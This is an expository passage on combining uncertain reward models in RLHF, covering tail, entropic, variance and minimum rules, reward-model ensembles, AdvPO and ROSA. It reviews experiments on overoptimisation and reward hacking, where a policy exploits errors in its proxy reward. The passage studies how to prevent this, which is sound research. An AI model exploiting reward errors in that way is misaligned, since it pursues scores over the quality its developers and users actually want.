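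Tail rules first sort the scores from lowest to highest. A low quantile is the score at a chosen position near the bottom, such as the third-lowest of ten. The worst-tail average is the mean of all the scores up to that position. In finance these are called value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR). In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) prefer the tail average, partly because a quantile does not depend on how bad the lower scores are. The two lowest of ten scores could be −2 or −200 without changing the third-lowest. They apply the tail average to a whole policy's results under many possible reward functions, but the definition is the same for a single response. With five reward models, the worst fifth is a single score, so both tail rules reduce to the minimum.

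RLHF methods can also apply CVaR to the policy's responses instead of to reward models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by scoring responses with a single reward model and maximising the average score of the worst ones. This discourages the policy from occasionally giving low-scoring responses, but it doesn't discourage bad responses that the reward model scores highly, because they aren't in the tail.

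The entropic rule gives a response the value

−β log E(exp(−r/β))

where E is the average over the reward models, weighted by credence if they are not equally likely to be right. The function exp(−r/β) is largest for the lowest scores, so those scores have the most influence.

Suppose eight of ten equally credible models score response D at 2, the other two score it at −2, and all ten score response E at 1.

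| Rule | Response D | Response E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1 |
| Variance rule, λ = 0.5 | −0.08 | 1 |
| Third-lowest score | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the three lowest | −0.67 | 1 |
| Entropic rule, β = 1 | −0.46 | 1 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 |

The mean favours D. The third-lowest score also favours D, by a wider margin, because it discards both low scores. The other rules favour E.

### An adversary who pays to change beliefs

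Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the entropic rule by imagining an adversary. The developer has a belief p about a response's reward, and for an ensemble p gives each model's score equal weight. The adversary may replace p with any other belief q in order to lower the expected reward, but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The response's value is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

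minimum over q of E_q(r) + β · KL(q ‖ p)

The solution uses the same algebra as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Write C for the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C. The total then equals

−β log C + β · KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so the adversary chooses q*. The value is then −β log C, which is the entropic rule.

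For response D at β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low-scoring models from 20% to 93%. This lowers the expected score from 1.2 to −1.73. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives a total of −0.46.

The value tends to the mean when β is large, because the penalty for moving away from p keeps the adversary close to it, and to the minimum when β is small, because the adversary can then put nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With k equally weighted models, the value is never more than β log k above the minimum, since the lowest-scoring model alone contributes at least 1/k of its exponential to C.

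If p is a normal distribution, then C = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and taking −β log C gives exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, it is the start of a series whose next term is κ₃/(6β²), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. The later terms shrink as β grows, so the variance rule is a good approximation when the adversary is weak.

The ten scores for response D are far from normal. The table uses their population variance, 2.56, and sets λ to 1/(2β).

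| β | Entropic rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 1 the variance rule is too lenient, because κ₃ is negative and the rule treats the two low scores as ordinary spread. Below about β = 0.55 it becomes the harsher of the two rules, and at β = 0.25 its value is lower than any model's score. As Hahami and colleagues point out with a similar ensemble, no change in the probabilities assigned to the ten models could justify such a value. It would make sense only if the scores were a sample from a normal distribution that extends well below −2.

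The variance rule also penalises high outliers. If eight models score a response at 0.4 and two score it at 4.4, the mean and variance are the same as for D. At β = 1 the variance rule therefore gives −0.08 again, although no model scores the response below 0.4. The entropic rule gives 0.62.

Despite this, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles. When β is small, a single low score can dominate the entropic estimate, and a few models will often miss the low tail, which makes the estimate too high on average. But the variance is also hard to estimate. By their formula, its relative error is about 71% with five models and 47% with ten. With so few models, neither rule is reliable at small β. A variance-rule value below the lowest score is a sign that the approximation has failed.

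### An exponential penalty from a single model

A single reward model can also supply a distribution over scores. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains one to output 19 quantiles for each response, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The training reward is the average of −exp(−λr) over these quantiles. All 19 contribute, with the low ones counting most, although Hahami and colleagues describe the method as optimising the lower quantiles. The reward ranks responses in the same order as the entropic rule with β = 1/λ, because each is an increasing function of the other.

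That transformation changes the gaps between the responses' scores, though, and the trained policy depends on those gaps. The entropic rule leaves a score unchanged if there is no uncertainty about it. Dorka's formula with λ = 1 turns such scores of −3, 0 and 3 into about −20, −1 and −0.05, so the step from −3 to 0 counts for about twenty times as much as the step from 0 to 3. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to avoid low scores even when there is no uncertainty.

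Dorka also interprets the spread as real differences between people's judgements, which more data wouldn't remove. On that reading, the penalty steers the policy away from responses that some users would hate, but is a poor guide to whether the reward model is mistaken.

### Whether the two uses of β should match

The β in the adversary's penalty represents how much the developer distrusts the reward models, while the β in the policy's KL penalty controls how closely the policy stays to the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but note that a developer could make one any multiple of the other.

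When the two are equal, the optimal policy under the entropic rule reweights each response by the harmonic mean of the factors exp(rᵢ/β) that the models would each apply alone. Averaging the scores leads to the geometric mean of the same factors, which low values affect less. For response D at β = 1, eight factors are 7.39 and two are 0.14, so the geometric mean is 3.32 and the harmonic mean is 0.63. A response with a reward of zero has a factor of 1, so averaging makes D more attractive than that response and the entropic rule makes it less attractive.

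Setting λ = 1/(2β) also removes a parameter and gives λ sensible units. If a developer doubles all the scores, the variance quadruples, so a fixed λ would penalise disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. Doubling β along with the scores halves λ and cancels the effect.

The formula can give extreme values, however. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of its training runs, which gives λ = 50. The same paper found that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n selection, and Banerjee and colleagues, who reuse the rule in training, cite 0.1 as that paper's best setting. A λ of 0.1 corresponds to an adversary with β = 5, which is 500 times the policy's coefficient. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for inaccurate variance estimates. This may partly explain the gap, but the gap is so large that it seems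 unwise to adopt the matched value without testing others.

### The case for a veto

The minimum rule values a response at the lowest score any reward model gives it, so one low score is enough to keep the value low. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* argues that this prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. It can be a different model for each response, so no single model has to be right about all of them. The earlier argument for asking before acting relied on a similar condition, that at least one plausible candidate gives an action a low score whenever the right reward would.

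If, for each response, at least one model gives a score at or below the true reward, the minimum score never exceeds the true reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead uses a single reward estimate and subtracts an uncertainty penalty large enough to keep the estimate at or below the true reward for every response.

Such a lower bound is useful when training searches for high scores. Let y be the response with the highest pessimistic score and y* the response that is truly best. Then

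true reward of y ≥ score of y ≥ score of y*

If the rule gives a lower bound on the true reward, the chosen response can fall short of the best response, y*, by at most the amount that the rule underestimates the reward of y*. An ordinary reward model doesn't guarantee this, because it can overestimate a single bad response by enough that the response is chosen.

This does not guarantee that training avoids overoptimisation. Suppose one response has a true reward of 10 and a minimum score of 0, and another has a true reward of 1 and a minimum score of 1. Both satisfy the condition, but training moves the policy from the first to the second, so the score rises by 1 while the true reward falls by 9. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes this as over-pessimism, where the agent underestimates high-quality policies and excludes them during training.

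Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They combine the mean with the worst-tail average, so the developer can decide how much expected performance to give up for protection against bad outcomes.

### A faulty low scorer

An invented example shows the downside of the veto when reward models make mistakes. Suppose each model gives low scores to 70% of bad responses and, by mistake, to 5% of good ones, and that the models' errors are independent.

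| A response is blocked if | Bad responses let through | Good responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The only model scores it low | 30% | 5% |
| Any of 5 models scores it low | 0.24% | 23% |
| Any of 10 models scores it low | 0.0006% | 40% |
| At least 2 of 10 models score it low | 0.014% | 9% |

With ten models, using the minimum score as the reward blocks 40% of good responses. Using the second-lowest score means two models must score a response low to block it. This cuts the figure to 9% and still lets through only about one bad response in 7,000. The minimum's extra protection hardly justifies blocking so many more good responses here. The figures for bad responses depend heavily on the models' errors being independent, since models that share an error all miss the same response.

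A model that scores everything too low does more damage, because the minimum always comes from that model, as in the earlier example of shifted scores. Using the second-lowest score instead would exclude it. A constant offset does less harm under the variance rule, because it raises the variance of every response's scores by the same amount unless the offset is correlated with the models' other disagreements.

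Developers can remove constant offsets before taking the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Inverting the formula for the optimal policy turns a trained policy π into an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), plus an unknown constant for each prompt. The method obtains several such rewards, centres each one using responses to the same prompt from a reserved part of the data, and takes the minimum for each response. Centring corrects a model that scores every response too low, but not one that wrongly gives a low score to a particular good response.

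### A growing ensemble

Adding reward models also lowers the expected minimum score, even if the new models are as good as the old. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in simulated robots that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions. Each model in its ensemble estimates the total future reward of an action. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, their expected minimum is about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean for 5 models, 1.5 for 10, 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500.

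The extra harshness helped in these experiments. On the two tasks where An and colleagues first varied the ensemble's size, training with larger ensembles produced better policies, and on one of the tasks stable learning required 500 members. The members disagreed most about actions unlike the recorded ones, so the growing penalty fell mainly on those actions.

Under the minimum rule, the number of reward models becomes a hidden setting for the strength of the penalty. Going from 10 models to 100 should make the estimates more precise, but it also adds almost a full standard deviation to the average penalty. The variance rule with a fixed λ, the entropic rule with a fixed β and a tail rule with a fixed fraction avoid this problem because, as the ensemble grows, each converges to a value that depends only on the underlying distribution of scores.

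### Rival values

The veto argument is stronger in one respect when the candidates express different values. If one candidate is right and its scores are accurate, the minimum can't exceed the right score, even if the developer doesn't know which candidate is right, so the developer no longer has to rely on some model catching each error.

In an ensemble trained for one target, a low score suggests that the other scores may be too high. But when the candidates have different targets, a low score from one that rewards brevity shows only that the response is long, and is not evidence of whether its high score for thoroughness is accurate. A veto makes sense if a low score means the response is unacceptable, but much less sense if it means only that the response is less than ideal.

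The minimum also ignores credences. In the earlier example, candidates 1 and 2 scored response A at 9 and 1, B at 6 and 6, and C at 1 and 9. Suppose a third candidate scores A and B at 0 and C at 0.5, and has a credence of 0.02, with the rest split equally between the first two. The minimum now selects C because the third candidate, which is almost certainly wrong, scores C half a point higher than A and B. The entropic rule at β = 1, with these credences as weights, gives A and C about 1.6 each and B 3.8, so it still selects B.

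A candidate with credence w can't lower a response's entropic value below the candidate's score, but it prevents the value from exceeding that score by more than β log(1/w). For the third candidate, this margin is 3.9 points. The margin grows as credence falls, so unlikely candidates have less influence but still have some.

All these rules score one response at a time, so they don't reward compromises that exist only across responses. With only the first two candidates and no response B, A and C would each have a minimum score of 1. A policy that alternated between them would average 5 under each candidate, but the minimum rule would still give it an average reward of 1 unless the developer applied the minimum to the policy's average scores.

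### Subtracting the variance or dividing by it

Banerjee and colleagues object to the variance rule for another reason. They define risk as the probability that training on noisy rewards fails to improve on the reference policy under the true reward. In one set of simulations, with 50 to 1,000 possible responses, they added noise of known variance to known true rewards. The noise averaged zero but varied much more for some responses than for others.

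Training on the noisy scores failed to improve the policy in 16% to 19% of cases. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from each score made almost no difference, and subtracting the full variance raised the failure rate to between 20% and 33%. The proposed alternative subtracts a baseline for the prompt from each score and divides the result by the variance. Combined with a matching limit on how far the policy can move, this reduced the failure rate to between 5% and 7%.

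Subtracting the variance can push the policy away from a noisy response, even though that response is no worse, on average, than a precisely measured one with the same true reward. Suppose a response scores 3 points above the baseline with a variance of 4. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, subtracting the variance puts the response 1 point below the baseline. Dividing the 3 points by the variance instead gives 0.75, so the policy still moves towards the response, but by a smaller step.

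These results support dividing when the policy update is small. The proof that dividing minimises risk covers only updates too small to bring any response's probability to zero, and the simulations mostly leave out a problem that arises with heavier optimisation. A search through thousands of responses tends to pick those with the largest positive errors, so their scores are too high even if the noise averaged zero before selection. Subtracting a penalty makes more sense under heavier optimisation, although the size of the penalty still matters.

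### The optimistic sign

Changing both signs in the entropic rule gives β log E(exp(r/β)), which equals μ + σ²/(2β) when beliefs are normal, so disagreement raises a response's value. Hahami and colleagues derive this version from a Bayesian interpretation of RLHF. They shift the scores so none is above zero and treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal". They average this probability over the uncertain reward and update the reference policy on the assumption that the response is optimal.

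The exponential function curves upwards, so a possible high score adds more to the average than an equally likely low score takes away. At β = 1, a response equally likely to score 3 or −3 gets a value of 2.31, which is higher than the value of a response certain to score 2. The pessimistic rule gives the same uncertain response a value of −2.31.

The resulting policy is a mixture of the policies that training on each candidate alone would produce. Candidate i is weighted in proportion to its credence times Zᵢ, the normalising sum in the formula for its optimal policy. This is equivalent to picking a candidate at random for each response, with a bias towards candidates that give high scores, and then responding according to that candidate's policy. The mixture doesn't favour compromise responses, even though that is the main thing a hedge should do. Bayesian reasoning also allows the developer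 to average the reward itself instead of its exponential, which gives the plain mean, with neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty.

Optimistic estimates are useful when a system can try an action and observe the result. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that, for exploration, researchers have used estimates one standard deviation above the mean, which encourage a system to try uncertain actions. If an action turns out badly, the system lowers its estimate. When a system learns only from fixed data, nothing corrects an overestimate, so the tutorial suggests using estimates one standard deviation below the mean instead.

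Training a language model against fixed reward models keeps reinforcing any response they score too highly, which is a reason to penalise disagreement between them. Developers who collect new comparisons between rounds of training can also add a bonus for disagreement when choosing which responses to send to annotators. The annotators' judgements may reveal that a response with a high optimistic score is very good or that its score is a serious overestimate. Until those judgements arrive, developers can train the policy on the pessimistic scores, which subtract the penalty.

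## What experiments with reward model ensembles found

Whether averaging reward models or penalising their disagreement helps depends on how the models err, so it needs testing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the mean, the minimum and the variance rule. It used a design introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement.

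### Five copies of one reward model

The gold model has 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The policy generated two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which was labeled better. In a second version of the data, the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree with each other at least that often. They then trained five proxies on the same data with the same settings, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

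Best-of-n selection went up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules ended with a higher gold score than the average single proxy, by about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimised, but the minimum and the variance rule did not.

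These percentages are hard to interpret because a gold score's zero point is set by convention. Win rates avoid this problem, and they make the ensemble's advantage look much smaller than the 75% figure does. With noisy labels and the same proxies, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single proxy's on about 58% of prompts under each rule.

The other optimisation method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy, eliminating it required β = 0.2, twenty times as much, and the final gold score was then significantly lower. This is probably the most useful result in the paper. A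 KL penalty discourages every move away from the reference policy, including moves towards responses that the reward model scores correctly. Because a disagreement penalty applies mainly where the proxies are unreliable, the developer can leave the policy freer everywhere else.

The two optimisation methods differ in how much of the gain comes from averaging alone. The table shows win rates against single proxy reward models when the labels are noisy.

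| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance rule | PPO, mean | PPO, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n, averaging brings most of the improvement, and the variance penalty adds between 1.5 and 3.6 points. With PPO, averaging the smallest proxies barely helps, and the penalty adds 7 or 8 points. The exact sizes of the PPO effects are uncertain, because they vary by 3 or 4 points depending on which single proxy is used for comparison, but the pattern fits another measurement. During PPO on the mean, the variance between the 44-million-parameter proxies grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the variance penalty at λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. A policy trained on the mean evidently drifts towards responses on which the proxies disagree.

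Ensembles of four or five proxies did noticeably better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five. The value of λ mattered little within a reasonable range. The gains also persisted with 35% label noise and when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

An ensemble also spares the developer from having to pick a single proxy reward model, which is hard to do well. The proxy with the highest validation loss, meaning the worst predictions on held-out comparisons, didn't lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. A developer who picked one proxy by validation loss, the usual test, could easily have picked a bad one.

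### What the design leaves out

Random label noise is a mild error because it shrinks the gaps between responses and makes them harder to estimate, but doesn't reverse their order. If 25% of labels flip at random, a response that the gold model always scores higher still wins 75% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. Real annotators can err consistently, for instance by preferring confident answers, and then more data or more reward models would reproduce the error. All five proxies were also trained on the same flipped labels, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training.

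The gold model is also an imperfect measure of quality. One test prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single proxy gave a long answer that kept repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum rule and the variance rule avoided most of the repetition, but the minimum policy put the airport 43 miles away and the variance policy put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. The paper presents such samples as strong qualitative results. They read better, but a 7-billion-parameter gold model may not penalize a wrong distance, and errors it doesn't penalize don't lower any method's score.

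*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* calls for replication with larger language models and other datasets. It also leaves open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep collecting new comparisons during training, which would correct some of the same errors.

### Sharing most of the network

Fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one, but every copy has to score responses during reinforcement learning. Five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters each total 220 million, a small addition to a policy of 1.4 billion, while five of 7 billion each total 35 billion.

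An ensemble takes less memory if its reward models share everything except their final layers, or heads. By Banerjee and Gopalan's figures, ten separate two-billion-parameter reward models need about 90 GB of storage, while ten heads on one shared network need 9.34 GB. One pass through the shared network also produces all ten scores.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested whether this less compute-intensive kind of ensemble still prevents overoptimisation. They compared three heads on a shared network with three separate reward models, taking the minimum score in both cases. The policy and the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. PPO on a single proxy overoptimised, while the two ensembles reached gold scores similar to each other. The shared version needed one pass over the comparison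 data, and the separate models received three. They claim large savings in memory and time but give no figures for them in the main results.

The ensemble of separate models might have performed better with more than three members. Ahmed and colleagues chose three, saying that earlier work had found no gain from four or five, but that work had found a noticeable gap between three and four. The two designs performed equally well with three members, but heads on a shared network might not keep up with a larger ensemble of separate models.

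Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds small trainable matrices inside a network whose original weights stay fixed, so the members can differ in more than their heads. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles were more effective than linear heads against reward hacking (a policy exploiting errors in its reward) in one comparison. LoRA saves memory, but each member still needs its own pass through the network for every response.

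### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, dispense with the ensemble. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of d numbers, the embedding e of the prompt and response, by a list of learned weights. If the comparison data contained many responses with similar embeddings, the data pin down the relevant weights well. The uncertainty of a score is then

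b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b sets the width of the confidence interval, and M adds up the products e eᵀ over all the responses in the comparison data, plus a small constant on the diagonal.

For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, the data consist of 99 responses with embedding (1, 0), and the added constant is 1. M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b. One with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b, which is ten times as large because nothing in the data resembles that response.

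The developer can compute M⁻¹ once, and each response then takes about d² multiplications. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with d = 4,096, the matrix has about 17 million entries, or 0.25% of the model's parameter count. The theoretical guarantee assumes an infinitely wide network, so the case for using the method on real models depends on experiments.

In those experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size and used a 13-billion-parameter gold model to score the results. The uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which takes up roughly as much memory, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts, and using five such models didn't help.

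AdvPO, the training method built on this estimate, also restricts the adversary. The minimum rule lets the adversary choose a different reward model for every response, whereas AdvPO makes it choose one set of last-layer weights, within the confidence region, for the whole policy. This is less pessimistic, because a policy's lowest average score under any single reward model can't be below the average of its lowest scores on each response. It also avoids the minimum rule's problem, described earlier, with a policy that alternates between responses A and C. AdvPO measures scores relative to acceptable reference responses, to keep the adversary from making every change look bad.

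For the final comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on human preferences. They used both GPT-4 and human labelling to judge the policies, because the order of the responses biased GPT-4's judgments. The table shows how often AdvPO won, tied and lost, in percent.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
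| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Five LoRA reward models | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

AdvPO wins every row, but not only because of its uncertainty estimate. On the summaries, it leads ordinary PPO by 57 points but PPO with reference responses by only 16, so good reference responses seem to account for much of the improvement. The comparison with the three smaller reward models also mixes the effect of the uncertainty estimate with that of model size, because a 7-billion-parameter reward model is likely to be more accurate than a 3-billion one even without an uncertainty estimate. The result supports using a fixed amount of memory for one larger reward model instead of several smaller ones.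 It is weaker evidence on whether several 7-billion-parameter models would do better still, because an ensemble of three appears only in the tests of the uncertainty estimate.

A single reward model also can't stand in for candidates that express different values, because its uncertainty shows only how unfamiliar a response is.

### Making uncertain moves expensive

Another option is to change the KL penalty instead of the score. An ordinary penalty gives every response the same weight. Banerjee and Gopalan multiply the penalty for each response by a measure of how much the reward models disagree about it, so the penalty is smaller when the policy moves towards responses on which the models agree. This is the practical version of dividing by the variance, which did well in the simulations described earlier.

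Their 2024 experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews by at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained 40 policies with the weighted penalty and 40 with ordinary PPO, and tuned the penalties so that both groups moved equally far from the reference policy. They then graded the results with a larger reward model.

| Policy | Mean reward | Variance |
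|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The weighted penalty cut both the variance and the average improvement by four fifths, the latter from 0.15 to 0.03. The paper describes the result as more stable and risk-averse, but whether it is safer depends on what counts as a bad outcome. If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the policies trained with the weighted penalty would fall below the reference policy's mean, compared with about 27% of the ordinary ones. This is because the lower variance doesn't make up for the smaller average improvement.

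In their 2025 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method in each setting and found no statistically significant difference in mean reward between the methods. For GPT-2, the mean was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the weighted penalty, so the penalty no longer lowered mean reward as it had in 2024. One change was that each policy now trained on the average score of the ten reward models instead of the scores of just one. The other settings used Mistral-7B and the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with large language models supplying a range of likely judgements for each text. The table shows the share of policies that did no better than the reference policy.

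| Policy | Source of the scores | Ordinary PPO | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The risk falls in every row, but the differences in score are small. For Mistral-7B with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the two methods average 29.21 and 29.25 on a scale from 1 to 100, with standard deviations of about 0.36 and 0.20. A policy that scores below the reference in this setting is probably below it by only a fraction of a point. Nearly half the ordinary policies scored below it, which is about what one would expect if training had no effect on average.

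The prompted scores also suit the method unusually well. The training reward is a random draw from the language model's range, and the midpoint of that range counts as the "true" reward, so the errors average zero by construction. The training procedure also receives the exact variance of the errors. A developer with five or ten reward models has to estimate the variance, and the models' errors may all be in the same direction.

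The weighted penalty's benefit depends on the reward models disagreeing more about some responses than others. If they disagreed equally about every response, it would be an ordinary KL penalty with a different coefficient. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the allowed scores from 1–100 to 1–10, the variance of the ordinary policies' rewards fell from about 4.5 times that of the weighted policies' rewards to 1.8 times.

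### Giving each candidate its own response

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to pessimism. Its method, ROSA, samples n responses to a prompt and finds the highest score among them under each candidate reward. It then averages these scores, weighted by the credence in each candidate. Training therefore encourages the policy to include at least one good response for each candidate among the n.

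In a group containing A, B and C, with the scores used earlier, candidate 1 gives A a 9 and the next-best response a 6, so A earns credit for 3 points. C earns the same from candidate 2. B, the compromise, earns nothing, because the best score under each candidate would be the same without it. With groups of two and equal credences, the optimal policy produces A and C 37.5% of the time each and B 25% of the time. With groups of eight, B's share falls to about 4%.

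A user who sees one response would have been better off with B, which scores 6 on either candidate. The ROSA policy averages 5.25 with groups of two and about 5.04 with groups of eight, and often scores 1. GX-Chen and colleagues say that ROSA produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. Their first theorem assumes that the candidates are equally likely and that each rewards a single, different response, so every choice among those responses has the same expected reward. If the credences are 0.55 and 0.45, the optimal policy for groups of two gives the first response 55% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.505, compared with 0.55 for always giving the first response. ROSA is therefore a hedge for when someone can look at several responses and pick one, or when a developer wants to keep options open for later training.

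Some of the experiments fit this purpose well. In one, a tiny network trained from scratch received two rewards that were exact opposites. Their average is zero for every response, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to satisfy each reward about half the time. In another, Gemma 2 2B solved mathematics problems under four candidate rewards, each of which accepted only correct answers within a particular range of lengths. ROSA matched ordinary training on overall correctness and produced answers in all four ranges. The longest range was perhaps not worth covering. One sample answer uses 4,245 characters on a short exercise with complex numbers, mostly because it explains the same steps repeatedly, while another from the same policy uses only 196.

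Another experiment compared ROSA directly with pessimistic ensembles. Each mathematics problem had eight judges, each of which gave 1 point to the answer it took to be correct and 0 to every other. Six, three or one of the judges were right, and the training procedure had no information about which. GX-Chen and colleagues report that ROSA was more robust than ordinary training and than training on the judges' minimum score or on their mean score minus the standard deviation.

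Simple arithmetic explains why the pessimistic rules do poorly here. With six correct judges, the right answer gets six 1s and two 0s, so its minimum is 0, like every other answer's. The minimum rule therefore gives the policy nothing to learn from, even when most judges are right. Subtracting the standard deviation works with six correct judges but not with fewer.

| Correct judges | Right answer, mean | Right answer, mean minus standard deviation | Answer that no judge accepts |
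|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | −0.21 | 0 |

When three judges are correct, the rule scores the right answer below one that no judge accepts, so training pushes the policy away from the right answer. In the earlier experiments, the main risk was that the reward models would overrate bad responses, and a cautious rule helps with that. These judges also give zeros to good responses, and a veto makes that error worse.

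When only one judge is correct and the other seven each accept a different wrong answer, averaging can't identify the right answer either, because all eight answers have an average score of 0.13. Ordinary training may then settle on whichever answer is easiest to produce, while ROSA encourages the policy to keep producing several of them. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the trained policies on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and counted a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers was right. ROSA did better on this measure too, but the measure favours policies that give varied answers, and a user who receives only one answer benefits less.

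## Choosing the weights during training

The minimum and the variance rule score one response at a time. A developer can instead apply maximin to the whole policy, by computing its average score on each candidate and training it to make the lowest of these averages as high as possible. This can favor different responses. Suppose two candidates score three responses as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The per-response minimum selects the third. A policy that gives the first two equally often averages 0.5 on each candidate, so it has a higher average score whichever candidate is right.

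The gain can be larger when the policy can offset a low score on one prompt with a high score on another. Suppose two prompts are equally common. Under candidates 1 and 2, the responses to the first score (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the responses to the second score (1, 0) and (0, 10). Every response has a minimum of 0, so the per-response rule gives the policy nothing to learn from. The best policy under the other rule chooses the (10, 0) response on the first prompt and the (0, 10) response on the second, and averages 5 under each candidate.

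A mix is acceptable when good results in some conversations can make up for poor results in others, as may be the case when a developer can't decide whether summaries should be complete or brief. But if candidate 2 measures whether medical advice is safe, careful advice to one patient doesn't make up for dangerous advice to another. Each response then has to satisfy both candidates, so a per-response rule is right.

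### A game over the weights

The lowest of several numbers is also the lowest weighted average that anyone can make from them. The maximin problem is therefore the same as

maximise over π the minimum over q of q₁ · E(r₁) + … + qₖ · E(rₖ)

where the weights q can't be negative and add up to one. This is the weighted sum from the expected-reward rule, except that an imaginary opponent sets the weights in place of the developer's credences. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the value of this game is the same whichever side chooses first.

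Training on the opponent's best weights can produce a policy that does badly on one candidate. In the example with three responses, those weights are one half each. The first two responses then tie at 0.5, so training could settle on either one, and each scores 0 on one of the candidates. A KL penalty removes this problem because each set of weights then has only one optimal policy.

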